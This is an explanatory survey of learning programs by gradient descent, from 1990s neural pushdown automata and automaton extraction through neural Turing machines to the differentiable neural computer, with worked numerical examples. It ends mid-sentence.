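# Learning programs by gradient descent, from neural Turing machines to networks that convert into code

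## What it means to learn a program by gradient descent

Program induction is the task of finding a program, or a network that behaves like one, from examples of its inputs and outputs. Given the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), for instance, a system should arrive at squaring and answer 100 for the input 10. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1970s. Their work led to the FlashFill feature of Microsoft Excel, which completes a spreadsheet column from a few cells that the user has filled in. Traditional methods search through candidate programs in a small programming language until one agrees with the examples. The number of candidates grows quickly. A formula in *TERPRET* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) gives more than three trillion possible circuits for just five logic gates and four wires.

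In the mid-2010s, several machine-learning groups built computers, interpreters and logic engines out of smooth functions. They hoped that gradient descent, the method used to train ordinary neural networks, would find the program.

Much of the interest in learning programs, rather than ordinary networks, came from length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. A loop that runs to the end of a list works on ten items or ten thousand. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence item by item and carry a state along, often fail on sequences longer than those in their training data, which Gaunt and colleagues attribute to their lack of explicit loops and branches. Networks still fail in related ways. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues trained models to shift a sequence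 of 20 items by one to five places, then tested them on shifts of six to ten. A network that read the worked examples along with the new input scored 100% on the familiar shifts and 0% on the larger ones. They also point to data efficiency, noting that symbolic methods can sometimes generalise from a handful of examples because a new task often only recombines operations that the language already has.

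A person can also read a program and check it. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) gives an example in which Alice shows Bob the pairs above and then quizzes him. However many answers Bob gets right, Alice cannot be sure that he has learned the rule and not a close approximation. If Bob writes down x², she can check the rule itself without asking more questions. Kant uses "program synthesis" for systems that output the program and "program induction" for those that only imitate it. The wider sense of induction covers both.

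### Loss, gradient and many steps

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets in the training examples, for example the squared difference. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every operation and multiplying derivatives along the way, so each operation needs a derivative.

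Gradient descent is harder to use for learning programs than for image recognition, because programs run for many steps and each step feeds the next. *Neural Random-Access Machines* (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015) describes a model with 14 built-in operations that may run for 20 time steps, so backpropagation can pass through about 280 operations in a row. If each operation multiplied the gradient by 1.1, the product would be about 390 billion. Researchers call this the exploding gradient problem. In these experiments, the gradients sometimes grew too large for the computer's ordinary number format, so Kurach and colleagues had to cap them, which is known as gradient clipping.

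Whether a training run succeeds can also depend on its random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. On their harder tasks, Kurach and colleagues found that usually only about 11% of seeds reached zero error, even with the best settings they had found. Without random noise added to the gradients, the share was about 1%. A claim that gradient descent "solved" such a task therefore means little without the number of runs it took.

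Many of these projects also relied on curriculum learning, which means training on easy cases first. Kurach and colleagues used an existing schedule in which difficulty is mostly the length of the input. The schedule raises the current level whenever the error rate falls below a threshold. It draws 65% of examples from about the current level or slightly above it, 25% from between the easiest level and roughly the current one, and 10% from all difficulties, so training includes long inputs from the start. Even so, with most settings, training on the hard tasks never got past the starting level. Gaunt and colleagues tried hand-made curricula on two difficult problems and saw no improvement, though their examples were few and short, which limited how much a curriculum could help.

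### Making a choice soft

The deeper difficulty is that programs consist of choices. Suppose a model keeps one score for adding and another for multiplying, and applies whichever operation has the higher score. Raising the lower score slightly doesn't change the output, because the model still applies the same operation, so the slope is zero. Where the scores are equal, the output jumps and has no slope. In both cases, gradient descent has no usable slope for adjusting the scores, which is why Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Programmer*, call the space of programs non-smooth.

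The usual remedy is to let every option take part. The softmax function turns scores s₁ to sₙ into weights

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

which are always positive and sum to one. Soft selection runs all the options and mixes their results in these proportions. A small change in a score now produces a small change in the output, and the gradient can reach the choice. This is a case of relaxation: a continuous problem stands in for a discrete one so that gradient descent can work on it. When an entire program executor consists of such smooth steps, it is a differentiable interpreter. A thesis chapter in *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) separates this from a neighbouring idea, where the algorithm is already known and researchers smooth it with respect to its input in order to train a network placed before it. Only the differentiable interpreter has a program left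 to find.

Discretisation follows training and usually keeps only the option with the largest weight at each choice. The discretisation gap is any performance the model loses in this step.

A small example shows how this can go well or badly. A model must choose between adding and multiplying, and its inputs are 3 and 5. Adding gives 8, multiplying gives 15. With weight p on adding, the output is

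8p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 7p.

If the target is 8, the squared error is 49(1 − p)² and its slope is −98(1 − p), which is −49 at p = 0.5. Raising p lowers the error, so training moves towards adding until p is close to 1. Rounding p to 1 then changes the output very little.

Training actually adjusts the scores that determine p, so the slope is multiplied by p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the slope for adding's score is −12.25. At p = 0.01, where almost all the weight is on multiplying, the error is nearly four times as large, but the slope is only about −0.96. A model that puts most of its weight on the wrong operation early in training is therefore slow to correct it. To counter this, Kurach and colleagues added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, and gradually reduced it during training.

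If the inputs are instead 2 and 2, both operations give 4, so the output is 4 for any p and the gradient is zero. Training only on such pairs, however many, would not determine which operation to choose.

Trouble arises when the inputs are again 3 and 5 but the target is 10. Setting 15 − 7p equal to 10 gives p = 5/7, where the loss is exactly zero, so the model has succeeded by every measure available during training. But neither adding nor multiplying turns 3 and 5 into 10, and after rounding to the larger weight the model adds and answers 8. More data can reveal the problem. If the true rule is "double the larger number", the target for inputs 2 and 4 is 8, which requires p = 0, so no single weight fits both examples. But a network that can set a different p for each input can still fit both, and the extra example then doesn't reveal the problem.

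Researchers can push a soft model towards a definite choice in several ways before they round it. One is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature and lower it during training. With scores of 1 and 0, the larger weight is 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.2. Macfarlane and colleagues do this and add random noise to the scores so that the weights imitate a random draw. They keep the soft program at the end, because a sudden hard choice could change how the optimised program behaves. *DiPRL* (2026), a method for learning programs that control an agent, uses an entropy term to drive the soft program towards a discrete one during training, so no further training stage is needed. None of these methods changes what happened at 5/7, because a sharper choice makes the fit worse if only a mixture fits the data.

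### Mixing values and mixing distributions

The false fit to 10 depends on averaging the answers themselves. Neural Programmer, the system of Neelakantan and colleagues, does this when the answer to a question about a table is a number. At each step it computes a count, a difference and the sum of every column, then outputs the total of these results, each multiplied by the weight on its operation (and, for sums, on its column). It averages thresholds in the same way. If a question mentions the numbers 50.32 and 20.21, a model that weights them equally compares the table entries with their average, 35.265. At test time the system switches to hard selection.

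The alternative is to mix probability distributions over values. In the example, the model would then hold 8 with probability p and 15 with probability 1 − p, instead of the single value 15 − 7p. A suitable loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the target. For the target 8, this is −log p, which is lowest at p = 1. For the target 10, the probability is zero at every p, so no weight makes the model look successful, and the failure is visible during training instead of after it.

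Kurach and colleagues built their machine on this principle. Each register (a slot that holds one number) stores a distribution over the integers from 0 to M − 1. To apply an operation m to two uncertain inputs A and B, the machine goes through all pairs of possible values and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the same result:

P(m(A, B) = c) = Σ P(A = a) · P(B = b), over all a and b with m(a, b) = c.

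This requires the values to come from a finite list, and the amount of computation grows fast with the list's length. Reading from a memory of M cells takes on the order of M² multiplications. Averaging values has no such limit and works easily with the decimals in a table.

The formula also treats A and B as independent, which they often are not. Suppose a program copies a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and then compares the copy with the original. The two always agree, but the formula treats them as unrelated and gives agreement a probability of one half. Mixing distributions rules out one kind of false success, but Gaunt and colleagues, whose gradient method makes the same approximation, warn that it can create points where training stalls with the weight spread over several settings instead of on a single program. They therefore started training from many random positions and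 counted how often it reached a correct solution.

### Where the program is stored

Suppose training has worked. What a person can do with the result depends on where the model keeps it.

A neural Turing machine, introduced in 2014, is a neural network with an external memory. At every step, a network called the controller decides what to read from and write to that memory. Whatever procedure the machine has learned is hidden in the controller's weights, so one can do little to check it beyond testing it on more inputs.

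Other models have an equally opaque controller but make it pick from a list of named operations. The learned program then becomes visible in execution traces, which record each step on one input. When asked for the difference between the sum of column A and the number of rows, a trained Neural Programmer chose sum (on column A), reset, count and difference. Neelakantan and colleagues inspected such choices by hand to confirm that the model's answers on their simplest dataset came from sensible steps. Each trace resembles a program but records only one run. A different question may produce a different sequence, and the rule that produces the sequences stays in the weights.

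The boundary is not perfectly sharp. In the model of Kurach and colleagues, the controller receives from each register only the probability that it holds zero. If the controller has no memory of its own, its discretised version is a finite table that maps patterns of zero and non-zero registers to operations. With few registers, the table is small enough to write out. Kurach and colleagues analysed by hand the circuits learned for copying an array and for adding one to each element, and concluded that these solutions work at any length, given enough time steps.

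A model can also keep its program in explicit parameters that can be printed as code. Gaunt and colleagues treat source code as a form with blanks for each instruction, the registers it uses, and the line that comes next. Each blank has its own softmax weights, which are discretised to give the final entry. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) extend this idea to the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. They restrict its parts so that each reads named variables and applies a rule that can be listed in full. They then train it through a relaxation, keep the most probable setting of each choice, and translate the result into Python by a fixed procedure.

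A decompilable network is a trained network that a fixed procedure converts into equivalent readable code. The code is equivalent to the discretised network, but not necessarily to the soft model from which that network was derived. The code may therefore behave differently from the soft model, a difference called the discretisation gap.

The definition has to include "readable" because a program can match a network exactly and still be too large for anyone to read. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) prove that, under a simplifying assumption about its normalisation layers, a transformer of the GPT-2 type can be translated exactly into a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. The size of that program grows exponentially with the size of the network, so they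 prune it and replace what they can with simple standard operations. They count the result as faithful if it gives the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. This method often produced short, readable programs from small transformers that generalised to longer inputs, but it failed on those that did not generalise.

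## Recurrent networks with stacks and the extraction of automata, 1989 to 1996

Around 1990, researchers began training networks by gradient descent and then turning them into discrete machines. These machines were automata, the simplest models in the theory of computation. Each network had to learn a formal language, a set of strings that obey some rule. It was trained on strings labeled "in" or "out" and then had to classify new ones.

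A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough to check the parity of a string of 0s and 1s, meaning whether it has an even number of 1s. Each 1 switches the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

No finite automaton can check whether parentheses are balanced in general, because the nesting can go deeper than any fixed number of states can track. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has a stack, a memory of unlimited size that gives access only to its top. The automaton adds a symbol to the top (a push) for each opening parenthesis and removes one (a pop) for each closing parenthesis. It accepts the string if it never has to pop an empty stack and the stack is empty at the end.

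Automata made a good test because researchers knew the correct machine and could check a learned one at any string length. Many of these experiments used second-order recurrent networks, in which the next value of state unit i is

Sᵢ(t+1) = g( Σ Wᵢⱼₖ · Sⱼ(t) · Iₖ(t) ), with g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The input Iₖ is 1 when k is the current symbol and 0 otherwise, so each weight plays much the same role as an entry in an automaton's transition table. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained second-order networks on labelled strings, and some of them learned to classify strings of any length correctly.

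### A stack with fractional symbols

Without a stack, a recurrent network trained on a language like balanced parentheses usually handles strings only up to a certain length. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993) therefore connects the network to an external stack. An ordinary stack would block the gradient, because a push either happens or does not, so each symbol on this stack has a length between 0 and 1. At each step the network outputs an action value A between −1 and 1. If A is positive, the network pushes the current input symbol onto the stack with length A. If A is negative, it removes a piece of length |A| from the top. If A is very close to zero, the stack does not change.

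Reading the stack needed a similar change. Sun and colleagues had the network always read one full unit of length from the top down. Suppose the stack has an "a" of length 0.9 on top, then a "b" of length 0.6, then a "c". After a pop of 0.9, the network reads 0.6 of "b" and 0.4 of "c". After a pop of 0.899, it reads 0.001 of "a", 0.6 of "b" and 0.399 of "c". Sun and colleagues interpreted these lengths as the probabilities that each symbol is on top. If the network read only the top symbol, it would read "b" after the first pop and "a" after the second, so a tiny change in a weight could change the reading abruptly. The neural Turing machine and the differentiable stacks of the 2010s also use blended reads from memory.

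The error was computed at the end of each string. For a string in the language, it was (1 + L − S)², where L is the total length left on the stack and S is the final value of one chosen state unit. This is zero only if the stack is empty and the state unit is at 1. For other strings, the error was zero if L was at least S. In theory, a pushdown automaton can signal acceptance by its final state alone or by an empty stack alone, but Sun and colleagues found that training seemed to need both. The exact gradient depends on the whole history of the stack, so they approximated it by assuming that pushing slightly more of a symbol on top moves an equal amount out of the bottom of the unit length being read.

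### Three languages

Sun and colleagues trained the network to recognize balanced parentheses using 50 strings of at most eight symbols. In five runs, it learned them all in about 100 passes through the data. It then classified every string of up to 20 symbols correctly, but it failed on longer ones because small errors in the lengths built up.

To extract a discrete machine, they rounded each action to a full push, a full pop or nothing, and rounded the state units to five levels. Beginning at the start state, they then fed in every possible symbol and recorded each new combination of state and stack reading until no more appeared. This produced a correct pushdown automaton. On random strings of 50 to 100 symbols, it correctly handled every string that the network had got wrong before rounding.

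Each string in the next language was a run of 1s followed by an equally long run of 0s. Training started with 27 strings. The researchers tested the network on longer strings, added its mistakes to the training set and trained it again. After five rounds, it correctly classified all of the roughly 2.1 million strings of up to 20 symbols. This procedure requires someone who already knows the rule to label the new strings.

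Palindromes with a "c" in the middle, such as "abcba", were much harder than parentheses because the network must compare each new symbol with a stored one instead of only counting. The standard networks failed even with hints. Sun and colleagues succeeded after giving the action a separate weight for each combination of input symbol, stack symbol and on-off pattern of the four state units, which have 16 such patterns. During training, they also told the network when a mismatch had already ruled a string out, by assigning the string to a "trap state".

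The trained network made four errors on the 29,523 strings of up to nine symbols. One was on "ababcbaba", a correct palindrome. By the last step, earlier pops had left so much residue that the network read about 65% "a" and 35% "b" instead of a pure "a". It popped only 0.28 of a symbol, and the stack was not empty at the end. After rounding, the machine classified all 21.5 million strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, but the test stopped processing a string as soon as it reached the trap state. Without that rule, some illegal strings, such as "bbcbabacabab", could leave the trap state, so part of the correct automaton came from the researchers rather than from training.

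### What a network can represent and what it can learn

In principle, a recurrent network needs no external stack. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that for any function a Turing machine can compute, some finite recurrent network with rational weights computes it too. A Turing machine is the standard model of a general computer, with a finite control unit and an unlimited tape. The network's running time grows only in proportion to the Turing machine's. They estimated that 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

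The proof splits the tape at the reading head into two stacks and stores each stack in a single number between 0 and 1. Written in base 4, the number has the digit 1 for each stored 0 and the digit 3 for each stored 1. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is thus 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum and clips it to the range from 0 to 1, which is enough for all the stack operations:

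- Pushing a 0 turns the value q into q/4 + 1/4, and pushing a 1 turns it into q/4 + 3/4.
- Clipping 4q − 2 gives the top symbol. For 13/16 this is 1.25, clipped to 1.
- Popping a 1 gives 4q − 3, in this case 1/4, which is the code for a stack holding a single 0.

The network can do more than a finite automaton only because its units can output numbers between 0 and 1. If they could output only 0 or 1, the network would have finitely many states.

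Siegelmann and Sontag work out the weights from a known Turing machine. Their theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find them from examples. The encoding is poorly suited to training because every pop multiplies the stored number by four, along with any error in it, so an error of 0.0001 exceeds 0.4 after six pops. Sun and colleagues also object that a small change in such a number can abruptly change which symbols it stands for, which makes it hard to use with gradients.

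Their palindrome experiment is another case in which a network could represent a solution but did not learn it. They prove that a third-order network, which multiplies state, input and stack reading together, can implement any deterministic pushdown automaton, including the one for palindromes. However, their third-order networks never learned that automaton from examples.

### Extracting an automaton by partitioning

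For finite automata, Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a general extraction method. It starts from the observation that the state vectors of a well-trained network tend to form clusters, which may correspond to the states of an automaton. The steps are:

1. Divide the range of each of the N state units into q equal intervals. This splits the space of state vectors into qᴺ boxes.
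2. Make the box that contains the network's starting vector the first state. It is accepting if the output unit is above 0.5.
3. Feed in each symbol. If the new vector falls in an unvisited box, create a state for it. Otherwise, just draw an arrow to the existing state.
4. Repeat from each new box, always continuing from the first vector that reached it, until every state has an arrow for every symbol.
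5. Merge states that behave identically, using the standard minimisation algorithm for finite automata.

Parity is a small example. Take a network with two state units that starts at (1, 0) and accepts if the first unit is above 0.5. On a 0, each unit subtracts the other's value from its own, multiplies the result by 1.5 and applies g. On a 1, the subtraction is reversed. With q = 2, the symbol 0 leads from the start to (0.82, 0.18), which is in the same box, so the automaton stays in its first state. The symbol 1 leads to (0.18, 0.82), which is in a new box and becomes the second state. From (0.18, 0.82), 0 leads to (0.28, 0.72) in the same box, and 1 leads to (0.72, 0.28) in the starting box. This completes the two-state parity automaton. With q = 4, the method finds four states, which minimisation merges into the same two.

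The network is less reliable than this automaton. Its two values move closer together with every symbol. After ten symbols they are 0.52 and 0.48, so a slight disturbance could reverse the answer. The automaton does not show this decay, because the method follows only the first vector in each box.

Something similar may explain why extracted automata did better than the networks they came from. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings classified by a random ten-state automaton. The networks misclassified 4.6% of test strings that were 1,000 symbols long, while the smallest extracted automata that agreed with the training set misclassified only 0.02%. With only 50 training strings, both did poorly, with error rates of about 60% for the networks and 42% for the automata.

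The extracted automaton also depends on q. Omlin and Giles show three different automata from a single network, for q = 3, 6 and 8, that all classify the training set perfectly. They recommend increasing q from 2 and stopping at the first automaton that fits the training data, which in their experiments was always the smallest. With 1,000 training strings, the other automata that fitted the training data misclassified 4.4% of the longest strings, about as many as the networks did.

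### Kolen's objection

If one network can yield several automata, it is unclear in what sense any of them is the machine the network has learned. Kolen argues in *Fool's Gold* that an extracted automaton may reflect the observer's partition rather than the network. In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if they produce the same outputs for every possible future input, and two vectors in the same box may not do so. In one example, Kolen starts a small network with no external input from 1,000 points within a radius of 0.01. By the seventh step the points give different outputs, and by the fiftieth they have spread over the whole region that the network visits. Points from the same box eventually separate however small the boxes are, so no finite partition gives a deterministic automaton.

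His other example has no network in it. A point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of "r" followed by runs of "l" of nearly equal length. The runs from points with many different speeds together form a language that requires a stack. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes too complex for any pushdown automaton, although the motion is the same.

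The rotating point shows that the complexity of a description can depend on how someone measures the system. It is weaker evidence about trained classifiers, because the point has no inputs or correct answers, while a classifier's accept-or-reject output is fixed before anyone partitions its states. The chaotic network is the more serious case, and training does not rule out chaotic behaviour. Kolen objects to using the extracted automaton to explain the network, but he accepts that extraction is harmless if the aim is only to obtain an automaton and then discard the network.

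### Extraction by queries

A later method treats the partition as provisional and tests it against the network's outputs. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite automaton from queries about whether particular strings belong to the language and whether its current automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, L* needs a counterexample. It separates two states when it finds a continuation that is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so it applies the definition of a state that Kolen accuses extraction methods of ignoring.

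A trained network can answer the questions about single strings directly. To check a whole automaton proposed by L*, Weiss and colleagues compare it with a second, rougher automaton obtained by partitioning the network's states, starting with a single region. When the two automata disagree about a string, the program runs the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, the program splits the region that caused the error. Every split and every state in the final automaton is therefore based on actual input strings.

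The method also works on much larger networks. For networks trained on random ten-state automata, it mostly produced automata of ten or eleven states within 30 seconds. Fixed partitioning with q = 2 divides the state space of even the smallest of these networks into 2⁵⁰ boxes. It did not finish in 1,000 seconds on the same networks and often created more than 60,000 states.

Even if the two automata agree, neither necessarily matches the network, and a finite automaton may be the wrong kind of description. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn languages no finite automaton can process. When Weiss and colleagues applied their method to networks trained on balanced parentheses, each counterexample typically led L* to add one more level of nesting. The extracted automata had reached depth eight when the 400-second limit ran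 out. The method also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

A network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the extraction soon showed that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes L* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the program ran out of time while refining it. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

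## Neural networks with an external memory, 2014 to 2016

A stack gives access only to its top symbol. This makes some simple tasks awkward, such as copying a list in its original order, because the last item pushed is the first to come off. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), from Google DeepMind, instead connected a network to a memory in which it can read and write any cell. The system is called a neural Turing machine because its memory serves the same purpose as a Turing machine's tape.

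They used the LSTM (long short-term memory) for comparison. It was then the usual recurrent network for sequences, and it has learned gates that control what enters its internal state. An LSTM must keep everything it remembers in that state, and its number of weights grows with the square of the number of units. In a neural Turing machine, the number of weights does not depend on the number of memory cells.

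### Reading and writing

The memory is a table with N rows, called locations or cells, each holding M numbers. Graves and colleagues used 128 cells of 20 numbers in every experiment. At each step, the controller receives the next input and what the machine last read from memory, then produces an output and the settings for one or more read and write heads. The controller can be an LSTM or a feedforward network. A feedforward network has no internal state, so any information it needs at later steps must be kept in the memory.

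Each head has a weighting w, a list of N numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to one. A read head returns the weighted average of all cells:

r = Σ w(i) · M(i).

Writing takes two steps, an erase and an add. The controller produces an erase vector e, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Every cell then changes to

M(i) · (1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·a,

where the multiplication by the erase term is done entry by entry. The old content of a cell disappears completely only if the head's weight on it and the erase entries are all 1. A cell with weight 0 stays as it was.

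This is soft selection applied to memory locations. It averages values rather than distributions, so a head that gives equal weight to two cells containing 3 and 5 reads 4. The machine therefore behaves like a real computer only when each weighting is close to 1 on a single cell.

### The four addressing steps

The controller outputs a few numbers for each head, and four equations turn them into the head's N weights.

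The first step is a lookup by content. The head outputs a key k, which is a vector as long as a cell, and a key strength β. The machine compares the key with each cell by cosine similarity, K[u, v] = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A softmax gives the content weighting:

c(i) = exp(β·K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β·K[k, M(j)]).

Next, a gate g between 0 and 1 mixes the content weighting with w′, the head's weighting at the previous step:

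b(i) = g·c(i) + (1 − g)·w′(i).

If g is near 1, the head jumps to whatever the key matches. If g is near 0, it stays where it was.

The head can then shift. It outputs a distribution s over allowed moves, for instance one cell back, none, or one forward, and the machine applies all of them in proportion:

h(i) = Σⱼ b(j)·s(i − j).

The indices wrap around, so the cell after the last one is the first. Unless s is concentrated on a single move, the shift blurs the weighting, and the last step sharpens it again with an exponent γ of at least 1:

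w(i) = h(i)^γ / Σⱼ h(j)^γ.

Together, the steps let a head find a cell by its content, move from that cell to a neighbour, or step through memory cell by cell regardless of content. Graves and colleagues point out that content lookup could do all of this in theory, since a cell's content could include its address. In their experiments, however, a built-in shift was essential for some kinds of generalisation.

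### One copy, cell by cell

Suppose the memory has four empty cells of three numbers each, and the machine must copy the items (1, 0) and (0, 1). The settings here are hand-picked to show the mechanism, and training would have to find similar ones.

1. The write head starts on cell 0, with weighting (1, 0, 0, 0). With the erase vector (1, 1, 1) and the add vector (1, 0, 1), cell 0 becomes (1, 0, 1). The first two numbers are the item and the third marks the start of the sequence.
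2. The gate is 0, so the head ignores its key. The shift puts 0.9 on moving one cell forward and 0.1 on staying, which gives (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). Sharpening with γ = 3 turns this into (0.0014, 0.9986, 0, 0).
3. The head writes the second item with the add vector (0, 1, 0). Cell 1 becomes (0, 0.9986, 0). Cell 0 changes slightly, to (0.9986, 0.0014, 0.9986).
4. The input ends, and the read head has to find the beginning. Its key is (0, 0, 1), with β = 10 and g = 1. The similarity is 0.71 for cell 0 and 0 for the others, if an empty cell counts as 0. The content weighting on cell 0 is then 0.997, and sharpening brings it almost to 1. The head reads about (0.999, 0.001, 0.999), and the controller outputs (1, 0).
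5. The read head moves on as in step 2 and reads about (0.001, 0.997, 0.001). The controller outputs (0, 1).

Sharpening matters more as sequences get longer. Without it, each move would leave only 90% of the weight on the correct cell, and after 20 moves that cell would have 12%. With γ = 3, the correct cell keeps about 99.9% of the weight, however many moves the head makes.

### Copying, recalling and sorting

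Graves and colleagues trained neural Turing machines with both kinds of controller, and a three-layer LSTM, on several small tasks. They then tested the networks beyond the training range, because they regarded generalisation far outside it as a sign that a network had learned a compact internal program.

In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of random 8-bit vectors and an end marker, then has to reproduce the sequence without further input. Training sequences had between 1 and 20 vectors. The neural Turing machines learned much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower loss, although the version with a feedforward controller had 17,162 weights and the LSTM had about 1.35 million. The machine also copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120 it repeated one vector, which put everything after it one place late. Past 128 vectors the head wraps around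 and overwrites the beginning. The LSTM copied sequences of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but failed on longer ones, and the correct part at the beginning became shorter as the sequence grew.

The evidence for copying consists of individual test sequences, without an error rate for each length. Some independent support comes from *Neural Turing Machines* (Aleš, 2016), a separate report on the copy tasks, which found highly accurate copies at six times the training length.

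Repeat copy adds a number that specifies how often the network must output the sequence before producing an end marker. Graves and colleagues trained both architectures on sequences of one to ten vectors, with one to ten repetitions, and both solved the task perfectly within that range. When the researchers doubled the sequence length, the neural Turing machine still performed almost perfectly. When they doubled the number of repetitions, it kept copying fairly accurately but miscounted, producing an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. The LSTM failed both tests. Graves and colleagues suspect that the counting failed because the network received the number of repetitions as a single scaled value, which does not extend easily beyond the range seen in training.

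In the associative recall task, the network receives a list of items, each made of three 6-bit vectors. It then receives one of these items again and has to return the item that followed it in the list. Training lists had two to six items. The neural Turing machine came close to zero error after about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. With a feedforward controller, the machine was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, and at 15 items its average loss was still below one bit per sequence.

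In priority sort, the network receives 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and must output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Both versions of the neural Turing machine clearly beat the LSTM, but the feedforward version needed eight read and eight write heads to perform best. Graves and colleagues had chosen 16 outputs to see whether the machine would learn heap sort, a standard algorithm that arranges items in a tree. It seems to have learned a simpler method. A linear function of the priority closely predicted where the machine wrote each vector, and the machine then read the memory cells in order. This method needs no comparisons between items, but longer lists would crowd more items into the same stretch of memory, and the experiment did not include longer lists.

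Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016), in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, later claimed that their network was, as far as they knew, the first to learn to sort from examples alone and generalise well to much longer inputs. They also objected to the amount of computation the neural Turing machine needs. Every read and write involves every cell, so copying n items with n cells takes about n² operations. Their memory is a binary tree with the data at the bottom, and the network reaches a cell by going left or right at each branch, which takes about log n decisions. They trained it with up to 32 cells and tested its generalisation on inputs of 65 to 128 items. In the main version, the network picks one direction at random according to its probabilities instead of mixing both. Ordinary backpropagation no longer suffices for this, so training relies on a reinforcement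 learning method that makes choices more likely if they led to good outputs.

Another task in the 2014 experiments depended less on exact procedures. The network had to predict the next bit in random sequences, each with its own statistics, which calls for counting how often a 0 or a 1 has followed each five-bit pattern. The neural Turing machine did slightly better than the LSTM but never matched the best possible predictor. In one case that Graves and colleagues examined, it appeared to have looked up the counter for the wrong pattern.

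### The pseudocode for copying

To find out how the machine copied, Graves and colleagues plotted the heads' weightings and the vectors written and read during one test sequence. Nearly all the weight was on one cell at a time, and the focus moved forward by one cell per step. The read head visited the same cells as the write head in the same order, and the vectors it read matched those that the machine had written. From this they concluded that the procedure was, in effect:

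1. Go to a start location.
2. Until the end marker arrives, write each input vector at the current location and move forward by one.
3. Return to the start location.
4. Read the vector at the current location, output it, move forward by one, and repeat.

They remark that a human programmer would do much the same in a low-level language. The pseudocode convincingly describes the plotted run and is consistent with the network's success on longer sequences. But people wrote it after watching the memory, rather than deriving it systematically from the 17,162 weights, which may also produce behaviour that does not appear in that run.

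The machine's errors show the difference. The pseudocode never repeats a vector, but the network repeated one at length 120. The network also lost count of repetitions after the eleventh, which a program that counted them would not do. The automata of the 1990s were open to Kolen's objections, but a fixed method produced them from the network, and researchers could run them on millions of strings to find where automaton and network disagreed.

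Associative recall shows how much inference such an interpretation can require. The read head appeared to jump straight to the right item. Graves and colleagues then noticed that the machine also wrote a different vector to memory each time a separator between items arrived. They inferred that this vector was a compressed version of the item just seen. When the query came, the controller recomputed the compressed version, used it as a key, and shifted by one cell to reach the next item. The explanation accounts for the plots well, but the contents of the compressed vectors remain unreadable.

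### The differentiable neural computer

Two years later, a larger DeepMind team published a successor in *Nature*. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) list three weaknesses of the neural Turing machine. It cannot ensure that blocks of stored data do not overlap, and it cannot free cells for reuse. It also keeps track of order only while it writes to neighbouring cells. Once the write head jumps elsewhere, the read head cannot recover the order of writes before and after the jump. The new system, the differentiable neural computer, keeps the content lookup and replaces shifting with two other mechanisms.

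The first is allocation. Every cell has a usage value u between 0 and 1. Writing to the cell with weight w raises it to u + w − u·w. After a read, the controller can release the cell through a "free gate", which lowers the usage again. To find room for new data, the machine sorts the cells from least to most used and gives each one the weight

(1 − its own usage) × (the product of the usages of all cells before it).

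If three cells have usages of 0.2, 0.9 and 1, their weights are 0.8, 0.02 and 0, so a write goes mostly to the least used cell, and the remaining 0.18 is not assigned to any cell. The weights jump when two cells swap places in the sorted order, but Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when computing gradients because they did not seem to affect learning. In one test the machine had only 10 cells for 50 input vectors, and it learned to free cells as soon as it had read them.

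The second mechanism records the order of writes in an N × N table of temporal links. The entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if the machine wrote to cell i directly after cell j. Each write updates it to

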